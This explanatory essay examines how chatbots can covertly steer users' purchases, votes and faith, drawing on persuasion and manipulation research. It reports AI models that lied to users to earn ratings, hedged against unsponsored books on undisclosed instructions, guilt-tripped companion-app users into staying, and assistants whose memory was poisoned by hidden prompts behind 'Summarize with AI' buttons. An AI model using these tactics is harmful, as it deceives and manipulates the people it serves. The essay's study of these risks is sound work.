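# How chatbots can steer purchases, votes and religious choices, and what the law says when users do not notice

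## What separates advice from manipulation, and what does "undetectable" mean?

More than a billion people now use chatbots. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that Xiaoice, a companion chatbot Microsoft created in 2014, had already drawn 660 million users by 2020. People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, and also for help with decisions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which introduction to astronomy to buy, which of two candidates for mayor to vote for, and whether to leave the church they grew up in for another faith. The replies are polite and well informed, but the chatbot recommends one publisher's book, describes one candidate's record more warmly, and dwells on the consolations of one religion. The user finds the replies helpful and acts on them.

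A chatbot may recommend a book because it is the best one or because its publisher paid for the recommendation. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on the reason, which does not appear on the screen. Both cases are steering, which means shaping replies in a way that makes a user more likely to choose one option, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering therefore includes good advice as well as manipulation. It is hidden when nobody tells the user about it and the user does not notice.

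### Language models and system prompts

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. The company that makes the model, called the developer, trains it on a very large amount of text and then on people's judgements of its replies, so that it tends to produce answers people rate highly. The chatbot in a shop's or a bank's app often comes from a different business, called the operator, which builds a developer's model into its own product. The operator instructs the model through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. A bookshop's system prompt might set the chatbot's name and tone, rule out medical advice, and tell it to recommend the shop's own titles whenever one fits. The model processes these instructions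 and the customer's question as one continuous text. Its output is also partly random, so two people who type the same question can get different answers, and neither can tell from a single answer whether any slant in it is accidental or deliberate.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes ways of influencing people using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work later. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer days, so late shifts would bring extra commissions, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can consider the argument or offer and reject it. Threatening to fire anyone who leaves early is coercion, because it leaves the workers only one acceptable option, though they still understand their situation and could explain why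 they stayed. If she is bluffing and has no power to fire anyone, she deceives them by causing them to hold a false belief. Deception is one tool of manipulation, which the paper defines as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Manipulation typically exploits a weakness in how the person decides, and it leads people to act on someone else's reasons while believing those reasons are their own.

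*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies this vocabulary to the text chatbots produce. A reply is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape what a user believes, prefers or does by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. The paper uses "persuasion" for both. Susser and colleagues use it only for changing someone's mind by giving reasons they can examine and reject, which is the clearer usage.

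Neither of the 2024 definitions mentions intent or whether the user noticed, which makes them easier to apply to a machine. But El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while also shaming the client's body.

Manipulation does not require a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a warning that your risk of dying from heart disease will triple. The warning is accurate if the risk goes from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, but people who hear only "triple" react far more strongly than people who hear the two figures. A fact-checker could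 therefore confirm every sentence about the book, the mayor and the church without settling whether the chatbot manipulated anyone.

Sunstein's test is whether an influence respects a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. An earlier version, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016), was whether the influence "sufficiently" engaged that capacity. Susser and colleagues objected to that wording because how much is sufficient is a question about values, and deciding what counts as "respect" raises the same difficulty. The test suits purchases and votes fairly well, but it suits religion less well. Sunstein grants that some decisions, such as falling in love, are properly nondeliberative, and for many believers a change of faith plausibly is too. An appeal to feeling is therefore little evidence of manipulation in religious cases. A better question, which Sunstein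 takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is whether the situation warrants the feeling.

Favoring one option does not prove that a chatbot is manipulating the user, either. A chatbot that recommends books has to put some title first, just as a cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) rejects the conclusion, drawn by some defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice looks that make one option likelier), that arranging the order on purpose is therefore harmless. In its example, a man named Jones cannot help bumping into people on a packed subway train, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes.

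### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation must be hidden, using two cases in which you love martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, your friends parade fine martinis in front of you, and you give in, knowing what they are doing. In the second, your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide to stay sober. On their view, only the second group manipulated you, even though you would call the decision a good one, because they arranged a choice that you took to be wholly yours. The second case is uncomfortably close to the chatbot's three replies. Nobody told you anything false, you came to no harm, and you have nothing to complain about unless you later learn why the articles appeared.

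People commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even when nothing is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. Sunstein's grandmother, who wanted a visit, told his mother, "We'll probably die soon." His mother felt manipulated, though nobody had deceived her. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees such pressure either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and simply acts on bad reasons. This reply preserves their definition, but it implies that an open guilt trip manipulates no one. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, make the weaker claim that more covertness will on average produce more manipulation, so covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but not a requirement. That seems right, though the disagreement matters little here. A user can recognise a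 companion app's open guilt trip and object to it, but has no such chance when the steering is hidden.

Sunstein's sharper objection is that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues say no, because people rely on reliable assumptions in daily life, and anyone can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden in the relevant sense if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures to drive smokers to drink. The same test works for chatbots. A customer using a bookshop's chatbot can assume that the shop wants to sell its own stock. Someone who asks a general assistant the same question may reasonably assume that no publisher paid for the answer. If a publisher did pay, the assistant's recommendation could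 be a hidden influence even if the bookshop's chatbot could make the same one openly.

### Must anyone intend it?

Susser and colleagues also require manipulation to be intentional, because people expect accidental influences in their lives but not meddling. Carroll and colleagues offer some support for this requirement in the case of AI systems. A system that is still trying out actions at random might once produce a covert and harmful reply, but "manipulation" seems too strong a word for an accident that isn't part of a pattern.

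The philosopher Kate Manne's example of Joan, retold in the Stanford entry, suggests instead that manipulation may not require conscious intent. Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. The entry also imagines an algorithm that tests different notifications and page designs and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes for a certain candidate. It could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Burtell and Woodside, who leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion, give a real case of unplanned influence. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended.

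Carroll and colleagues suggest attributing intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they admit that researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for intent: the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or the foreseeable effect, as in negligence law. Foreseeability looks the most usable because it depends on what a careful company should have expected, and doesn't require anyone to establish what a person or an AI system was thinking.

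Manipulation is hard to prove even with an agreed definition. Susser and colleagues call it a "success concept", meaning that, like deceiving and unlike lying, it has happened only if it worked. Proving it requires evidence of the influencer's intentions and of the target's beliefs and actions, and they warn that evidence of the effect may be difficult or impossible to get. They therefore focus instead on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

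### Who might be behind a lean

The chatbot's bias toward one publisher's astronomy book could have several causes. The developer may have trained the model to favour the book, or the operator may have asked for this in the system prompt. An advertiser may have bought the placement, as in Burtell and Woodside's imagined example of a virtual romantic partner that suggests dinner at a restaurant that pays for "airtime". An outsider with no control over the model or the product may also have planted text on web pages that the chatbot draws on.

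The lean may also be unintended. If the training data praised that publisher's books more often, the model may reproduce the praise. Carroll and colleagues note that models can pick up manipulative habits from human writing in the same way, and that training on human approval can reward a reply for sounding authoritative when it is wrong. Unintended leans are a problem for any rule that relies on disclosure, because a company cannot disclose a lean it does not know about.

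### Four things a user can miss

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They point out that people can be unaware of several aspects of this attempt, four of which matter for a chatbot's advice.

Users may not know that they are talking to a machine. In 2022 Meta entered Cicero, an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people. Cicero came first, and according to Burtell and Woodside, the organisers revealed only afterwards that it was an AI. A plain notice would solve this problem, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice already know that it is a machine.

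A user may understand how a chatbot works but not know that it has a goal beyond answering the question, such as selling one publisher's stock. A label on the reply could also solve this problem, if someone knows about the goal and discloses it.

The technique is harder to expose. El-Sayed and colleagues stress that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each message, and that long conversations let it influence the user in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. A conversation that ends in a change of church might begin with loneliness, move to the value of community, and turn to a particular congregation weeks later, without any message looking like a pitch. A user who knew from the start that the chatbot favoured that congregation could still miss how the conversation led there.

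Finally, a user may not notice that their choice changed. Someone can know about the machine, its sponsor and its methods and still believe they would have bought the same book anyway. Sometimes they are right, but neither introspection nor a label can show whether they are, because they never see what they would have chosen without the chatbot.

Because of these distinctions, a figure for how many users "detected" steering means little until one knows what the researchers asked about. The same person may notice the sponsor but not the effect on their choice. Carroll and colleagues also warn that people asked whether they noticed may be mistaken about how the system works, and that the question itself can prompt a yes.

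Steering that escapes every user may still be fairly easy for an outside examiner to find. The user sees one conversation, but an examiner can put the same question to the chatbot thousands of times, swap the names of the two candidates and count the differences. The totals can reveal a lean too slight to show in any single reply. However, if a chatbot adapts to one person over months of private conversation, an examiner who starts afresh may never reproduce what that person saw. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar obstacle with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video and social media sites. Outsiders rarely get access to these systems, and the companies have little reason to grant it when the findings could embarrass them. Even evidence that a chatbot leans does not show that any particular user would otherwise have bought a different book, voted for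 the other candidate or stayed in their old church.

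## How can a chatbot be made to steer its users?

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which of two invented candidates for mayor, Ana Ruiz and Paul Dean, would do more about housing. A neutral reply might read like this:

> Both candidates want more homes. Ruiz chaired the council's housing committee for four years, during which the city approved 1,200 flats and builders finished 400. She wants large developments to include some cheaper units. Tenants' groups support that, and builders say it would slow construction. Dean ran a construction firm for twenty years. He wants to cut the wait for a building permit from twelve months to six. Builders support that, and the planning office says it would need more staff. Neither has published a full costing. Which matters more to you, cheaper units or faster building?

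The next reply draws on the same facts but favours Ruiz. The letters mark the differences.

> Ruiz has the longer record on housing policy (a). While she chaired the council's housing committee, the city approved 1,200 flats (b). She now wants large developments to include homes that ordinary families can afford (c), and tenants' groups support the idea (d). Dean, a former construction executive (e), wants to cut the wait for a building permit from twelve months to six. The planning office says that would need more staff (f), and he has not published a full costing (g). Shall I explain what Ruiz's plan could mean for renters like you? (h)

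- (a) The reply opens with time in office, a yardstick on which Ruiz wins, instead of what the two have in common.
- (b) The figure for finished flats, 400, has gone.
- (c) "Some cheaper units" has become "homes that ordinary families can afford".
- (d) The tenants' support stays and the builders' objection disappears.
- (e) Twenty years of running a firm has shrunk to a job title that hints at a vested interest.
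- (f) For Dean, the objection stays and the support disappears.
- (g) Neither candidate has published a costing, but the reply mentions this only for Dean.
- (h) The neutral reply asked about the voter's priorities. This one offers more about Ruiz.

Nothing in the second reply is false. Economists study this kind of influence with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011. A sender commits to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule draws the correct conclusions from what the sender reveals. Suppose an astronomy book suits 30% of customers, and customers buy a book only if it is at least 50% likely to suit them. Nobody buys it with no information, and 30% buy it with full information. If a chatbot recommends the book to everyone it suits and to three in seven of the others, 60% of customers get the recommendation (0.3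 + 0.7 × 3/7). The book suits half of them, which is just enough to make buying reasonable. Sales are double what they would be with full information, even though the customers know the chatbot's rule. A customer who mistakes the recommendation for neutral advice is even easier to steer.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this framework to train a small open model to choose what to disclose, after which it performed comparably to much larger models. The receivers it tried to persuade were also language models, and the 45 human participants only checked whether the receivers' changes of mind looked reasonable. The study is therefore better evidence that developers can train this skill than that it works on people.

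### Training data, later training and the system prompt

The tilt toward Ruiz could have entered at several points, the earliest being the training data. Developers decide what to include, but they choose mostly from text that others have put on the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state media through the web data that models learn from. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. In Uyghur, state media made up as much as 17.8% of all web data. These figures measure exposure to state media, and a model's answers may not lean in proportion to it.

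A developer can filter material out of a model's training data, as the makers of the multilingual model TildeOpen did with Russian state propaganda, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Filtering also influences what the model tends to say, even when it is done for good reasons. The developer may keep records of what it removed, but users cannot trace a reply back to a particular page.

Developers have more direct control in later training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The developer first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores can reward accuracy, safety, users' approval or anything else the developer can measure, including how far a reply changes people's minds. This training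 affects the model's tone, readiness to agree and choice of arguments in every conversation. The evidence of it is in the company's training records and in billions of numbers inside the model, which nobody can simply read.

The system prompt is easier to change and inspect. An operator could produce most of the tilted reply above by adding one sentence, such as "present Ruiz's housing record favourably", and delete it the day after the election. The prompt is plain text, so a company that keeps old versions can show exactly which instructions its chatbot had and when.

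In May 2025, a clumsy instruction of this kind led Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to keep bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok answered and then went on about attacks on white farmers. According to xAI's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), someone bypassed the company's review process at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

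People noticed this because the claims appeared repeatedly in public replies to unrelated posts. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would not have affected answers about baseball, and people who asked about South Africa would have had no other answer to compare with theirs. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how often users would notice a carefully written instruction. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, IT-Online reported. Outsiders can now read the instructions, but they have to trust that Grok uses the published version, and the prompts don't show leanings that come from training.

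### Sources, memory and suggested questions

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add passages from the results to the text the model processes. Whoever runs the search decides which pages rank highest, and a chatbot's operator can restrict the search to the operator's own catalogue. The model may then summarise its sources faithfully and still give a one-sided answer, because it never received the other side's pages. Links under the reply show which pages the chatbot used but not which ones it left out.

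Outsiders can influence the same step by publishing pages for chatbots to find. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. Such text can reach a chatbot both through its training data and through a live search. The pages are public, so investigators can find them even when the owners hide their identity.

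A chatbot can also be made to steer users through its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The operator decides what the chatbot stores and how it uses those notes, and the content normally comes from the user's own remarks. But Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A user who asks for a product recommendation weeks later may get a biased answer as a result. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many recommendations changed. Users who look can find traces of the instruction in the link and, if the product has one, in the list of memories.

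The operator also chooses the suggested questions that many chatbots show as buttons under a reply. Someone who reads the neutral reply about Ruiz and Dean and then sees the buttons "How would Ruiz help renters?" and "Why do planners doubt Dean?" may click both, get accurate answers and still come away with a one-sided impression. Steering users this way is plausible, but there is much less evidence about it than about training or prompts. Users can see the buttons, but no record of them remains after the conversation unless someone keeps one.

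Lachman (2026) argues in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that an AI leaves no trace when it personalises every message for one person. But the company that runs the chatbot often has a log, so the problem for watchdogs is getting access to it.

### Which of these controls adds the most persuasion?

The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control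 group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Change | Added effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people, open models | 0.26 (indistinguishable from zero) |
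| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them probably comes from OpenAI's later training. That gap is larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The method of picking replies uses a reward model, which has learned from past conversations to predict which reply will shift the user furthest. It raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need a leading laboratory's best model, or the laboratory's permission, to run a chatbot this persuasive.

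Personalisation had less effect than many people had feared. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites Salvi and colleagues (2025), who found an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. But that study compared a personalised GPT-4 with human debaters who had no information about their opponents, so its figure combines the effects of the machine and the personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without the data, which is a better test of personalisation alone. However, their models were given only a few demographic facts and the user's opinion on the issue, far less information than an assistant has after a year of conversations with someone.

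Of the eight prompts tested, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Prompts based on moral appeals, or on the patient listening that canvassers practise, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect across conditions. These are correlations, but a later experiment supports them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against champion debaters who had trained against the AI, and the AI won by 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead disappeared. Because the limit also changed speed and length, the experiment doesn't completely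 isolate the effect of the claims. The researchers also don't know why more claims persuade. Each may add a little, one may happen to suit the listener, or the number alone may make a case look strong.

In the 2025 experiments, a fact-checking model judged 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Users were also poor at spotting the errors. In the 2026 study, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or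 made things up.

All these experiments measured how far a chatbot can move the opinions of paid participants by arguing a case at length. A slight bias in a single reply would presumably have less effect. The experiments also do not cover the techniques that work in shopping, which researchers have measured separately.

### Steering that nobody ordered

People tend to like replies that agree with them, so training a model on their approval can make it agree too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes a Japanese example in which models' answers leaned toward the ruling party when users gave no policy positions, but moved substantially toward users' positions when they stated them. Even without favoring a candidate, such a chatbot can make someone who already leans toward one surer of that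 choice.

Worse habits can develop in the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, in one example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is harder for users to catch than a false confirmation, which they would discover when they found they had no ticket.

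In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, such as drug use, while giving everyone else sound advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Because the users were simulated and the model was small even for its time, the experiment shows a risk of the training method more than it measures how any product behaves.

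Within months, a milder case occurred in a real product. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded that the changes, including the new reward, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the update partly because the small group of users who tried it had liked it, and began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after the rollout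 was complete.

Training for commercial goals can have similar side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. An operator who trained a model only to increase sales could get deceptive replies without asking for them.

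### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you"), some hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and some described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics. That suggests they are avoidable, but the audit can't show whether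 the other companies wrote them into a prompt, trained their models for longer sessions or left in place what the models had picked up from human writing.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When it replied with a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and enjoyment explained none of it. After the guilt line, people stayed for 42 seconds. In a sample of participants who replied to one of the tactics, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely.

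In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and said how they would react if the app were theirs. The guilt-tripping message and the one about grabbing the user's arm made participants more likely to say they would quit the app, warn others and hold the company liable. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people chatting longest, had no detectable effect on any of these responses, though participants rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

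## Can a chatbot change what people buy without their noticing?

Shopping gives researchers a firmer measure than minutes spent in a chat, because at the end a person has picked one product and left the others. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used books. In January and February 2026 they recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles costing between $2.99 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. At random, the researchers marked a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, then promoted those books in one of five ways:

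- Search: an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two unlabelled sponsored books at the top.
- Chat placement: a chatbot answered each request with five books in a row that the user could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, with its normal catalogue description.
- Persuasion: the layout was the same, but the system prompt told the model to nudge users strongly toward the sponsored book and never to mention the sponsorship.
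- Labelled persuasion: the model had the same goal, but participants got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of them.
- Concealed persuasion: the prompt told the model to persuade without arousing suspicion, for instance by keeping all the descriptions to a similar length.

In the four chat conditions, each participant talked to one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2.

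| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1, before debriefing | Kept it, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
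| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and people using the search page did not pick one measurably more often. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that only listed the sponsored book first raised the rate by 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised it by another 34 points. The five models were about equally effective.

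The table gives two measures of detection. The survey first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the average share of those picks that really were sponsored, counting everyone who reported no bias as zero. Most people reported no bias. Among the few who did report it, about 80% of picks were correct under open persuasion and about 68% under concealed persuasion. On the search page, about 24% were correct, little better than guessing. Some people apparently report bias whatever they have seen, and concealed persuasion did not detectably raise the number of reports above that background level.

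### Why the label did so little

With both the warning and the label, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference could be due to chance, as the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4. A label may therefore help somewhat, but the share remained well above the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot did not try to persuade them.

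The "Sponsored" label identified the product, but the models used their sales tactics just as heavily as before. A shopper who read the label could still see one glowing description beside four dull ones. Sometimes the models presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

Only 39.9% reported bias after an explicit warning, but that figure doesn't measure how many people saw the labels, because a person who had read every label might reasonably think that open promotion is not bias. Participants' behaviour after the researchers explained the whole experiment is a better clue. Those in the labelled condition then gave up their books at the same rate as those who had seen no labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

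### A thousand shoppers

If 1,000 people used a bookshop's chatbot with the concealed prompt and the study's rates held, about 407 would choose a sponsored book, compared with 224 using the search page. That is about 183 extra sponsored choices, with a margin of error from roughly 95 to 270. The gain would be about 138 compared with a chatbot that simply lists the sponsored book first.

About 146 of the 1,000 report bias. But about 117 would have reported it on the search page too, so the concealed persuasion accounts for at most about 30 of these reports, and possibly none. If the people it swayed notice bias at the same rate as everyone else, about 27 of the 183 notice it and 156 do not. Even if all 146 were among the 183, the other 37 would have noticed nothing.

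No one can tell which 183 buyers were steered, because the shop's records look the same for them as for the 224 who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

Concealment also reduced the sponsor's sales. The openly pushy chatbot won about 612 sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers, and 777 of every 1,000 shoppers still reported no bias. A shop that cared only about immediate sales would therefore have little reason to conceal its promotion.

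### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' descriptions into eleven tactics, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Under open persuasion, superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than of unsponsored ones. Connections to the user's tastes appeared 65 points more often. For the unsponsored books, the models added caveats and warnings 55 points more often and wrote flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare, with a gap of 3 points.

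The researchers then checked which tactics were associated with sponsored choices. Conversations in which the model hedged about every unsponsored book but never about the sponsored one were 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than otherwise similar conversations in which it treated all the books the same. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 11.8 for links to the user's tastes. Praise had no detectable association with the outcome.

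A chatbot selling one astronomy book might therefore succeed by saying that a rival "can be heavy going for beginners". The remark may be true and sounds candid, so the user has no reason to object to it. When the researchers asked the models to conceal what they were doing, the models mostly closed the gap in flat descriptions (from 42 points to 8) but kept much of the gap in hedging (from 55 points to 38).

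These figures are only associations. The researchers assigned the instruction to persuade at random, but each model chose its tactics in response to the shopper. Someone who asks for a light holiday read gives the model an obvious reason to warn against four serious novels, and may also be easy to convince that the fifth book fits. Hedging and success would then occur together even if hedging did not cause the success. The null result for praise is weaker still, because almost every sponsored description contained praise, leaving hardly any conversations for comparison. The human coders also agreed less on flat description than on any other tactic. Only an experiment that assigned the tactics themselves at random could show whether they affect what shoppers choose.

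Political persuasion seems to work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting a chatbot to use facts and evidence worked best on political issues, whereas here the chatbot described sponsored books in slightly less analytical language than it used for rival books.

### Was a satisfied buyer harmed?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. About a third in every condition kept it, and the differences between conditions could be due to chance. This supports the claim that persuasion did not make people value their choice less. Salvi and colleagues go further and conclude that the models had produced genuine conviction. But few participants were strongly attached to their choice, since most gave it up for $1 when the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. The rates also cover everyone in a condition, including the 59% under concealed persuasion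 who chose an unsponsored book.

The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and offered the choice again. Under concealed persuasion, 24 of about 154 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and three switched the other way. On the search page, 10 of about 133 gave up their book and five switched the other way, a change small enough to be due to chance. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a similar reaction to a chatbot that wove personalised ads into its replies. Participants called the ads manipulative once they knew about them.

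Most shoppers who had kept their book still kept it after the explanation, and it is hard to say what they had lost. They were as confident as the search users that the book suited them, and as likely to say they would read it within a month. The sponsored title had been picked at random from five good matches for the request, so on average it should have suited them as well as the other four. In Susser and colleagues' view, the chatbot still wronged them, because they acted on the shop's reasons while believing those reasons were their own. Buyers' satisfaction is also poor evidence that nothing went wrong, since they never learn how much they would have liked a book that the chatbot played down. The loss to the other books' authors and publishers is easier to measure, at a combined 183 sales per 1,000 shoppers.

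The buyer's loss was small partly because of the experiment's design. A real sponsor may pay to promote something worse or more expensive. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models a choice between two flights and a mild instruction to favour the sponsored one, which cost nearly twice as much. The marketing firm Goodie reports that 18 of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up, found that users could defeat such recommendations in twelve models with a short request for a comparison table. Neither result shows how many travellers would have bought the sponsored ticket, but those who did would have lost money even if they liked the flight.

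### How far the book result carries

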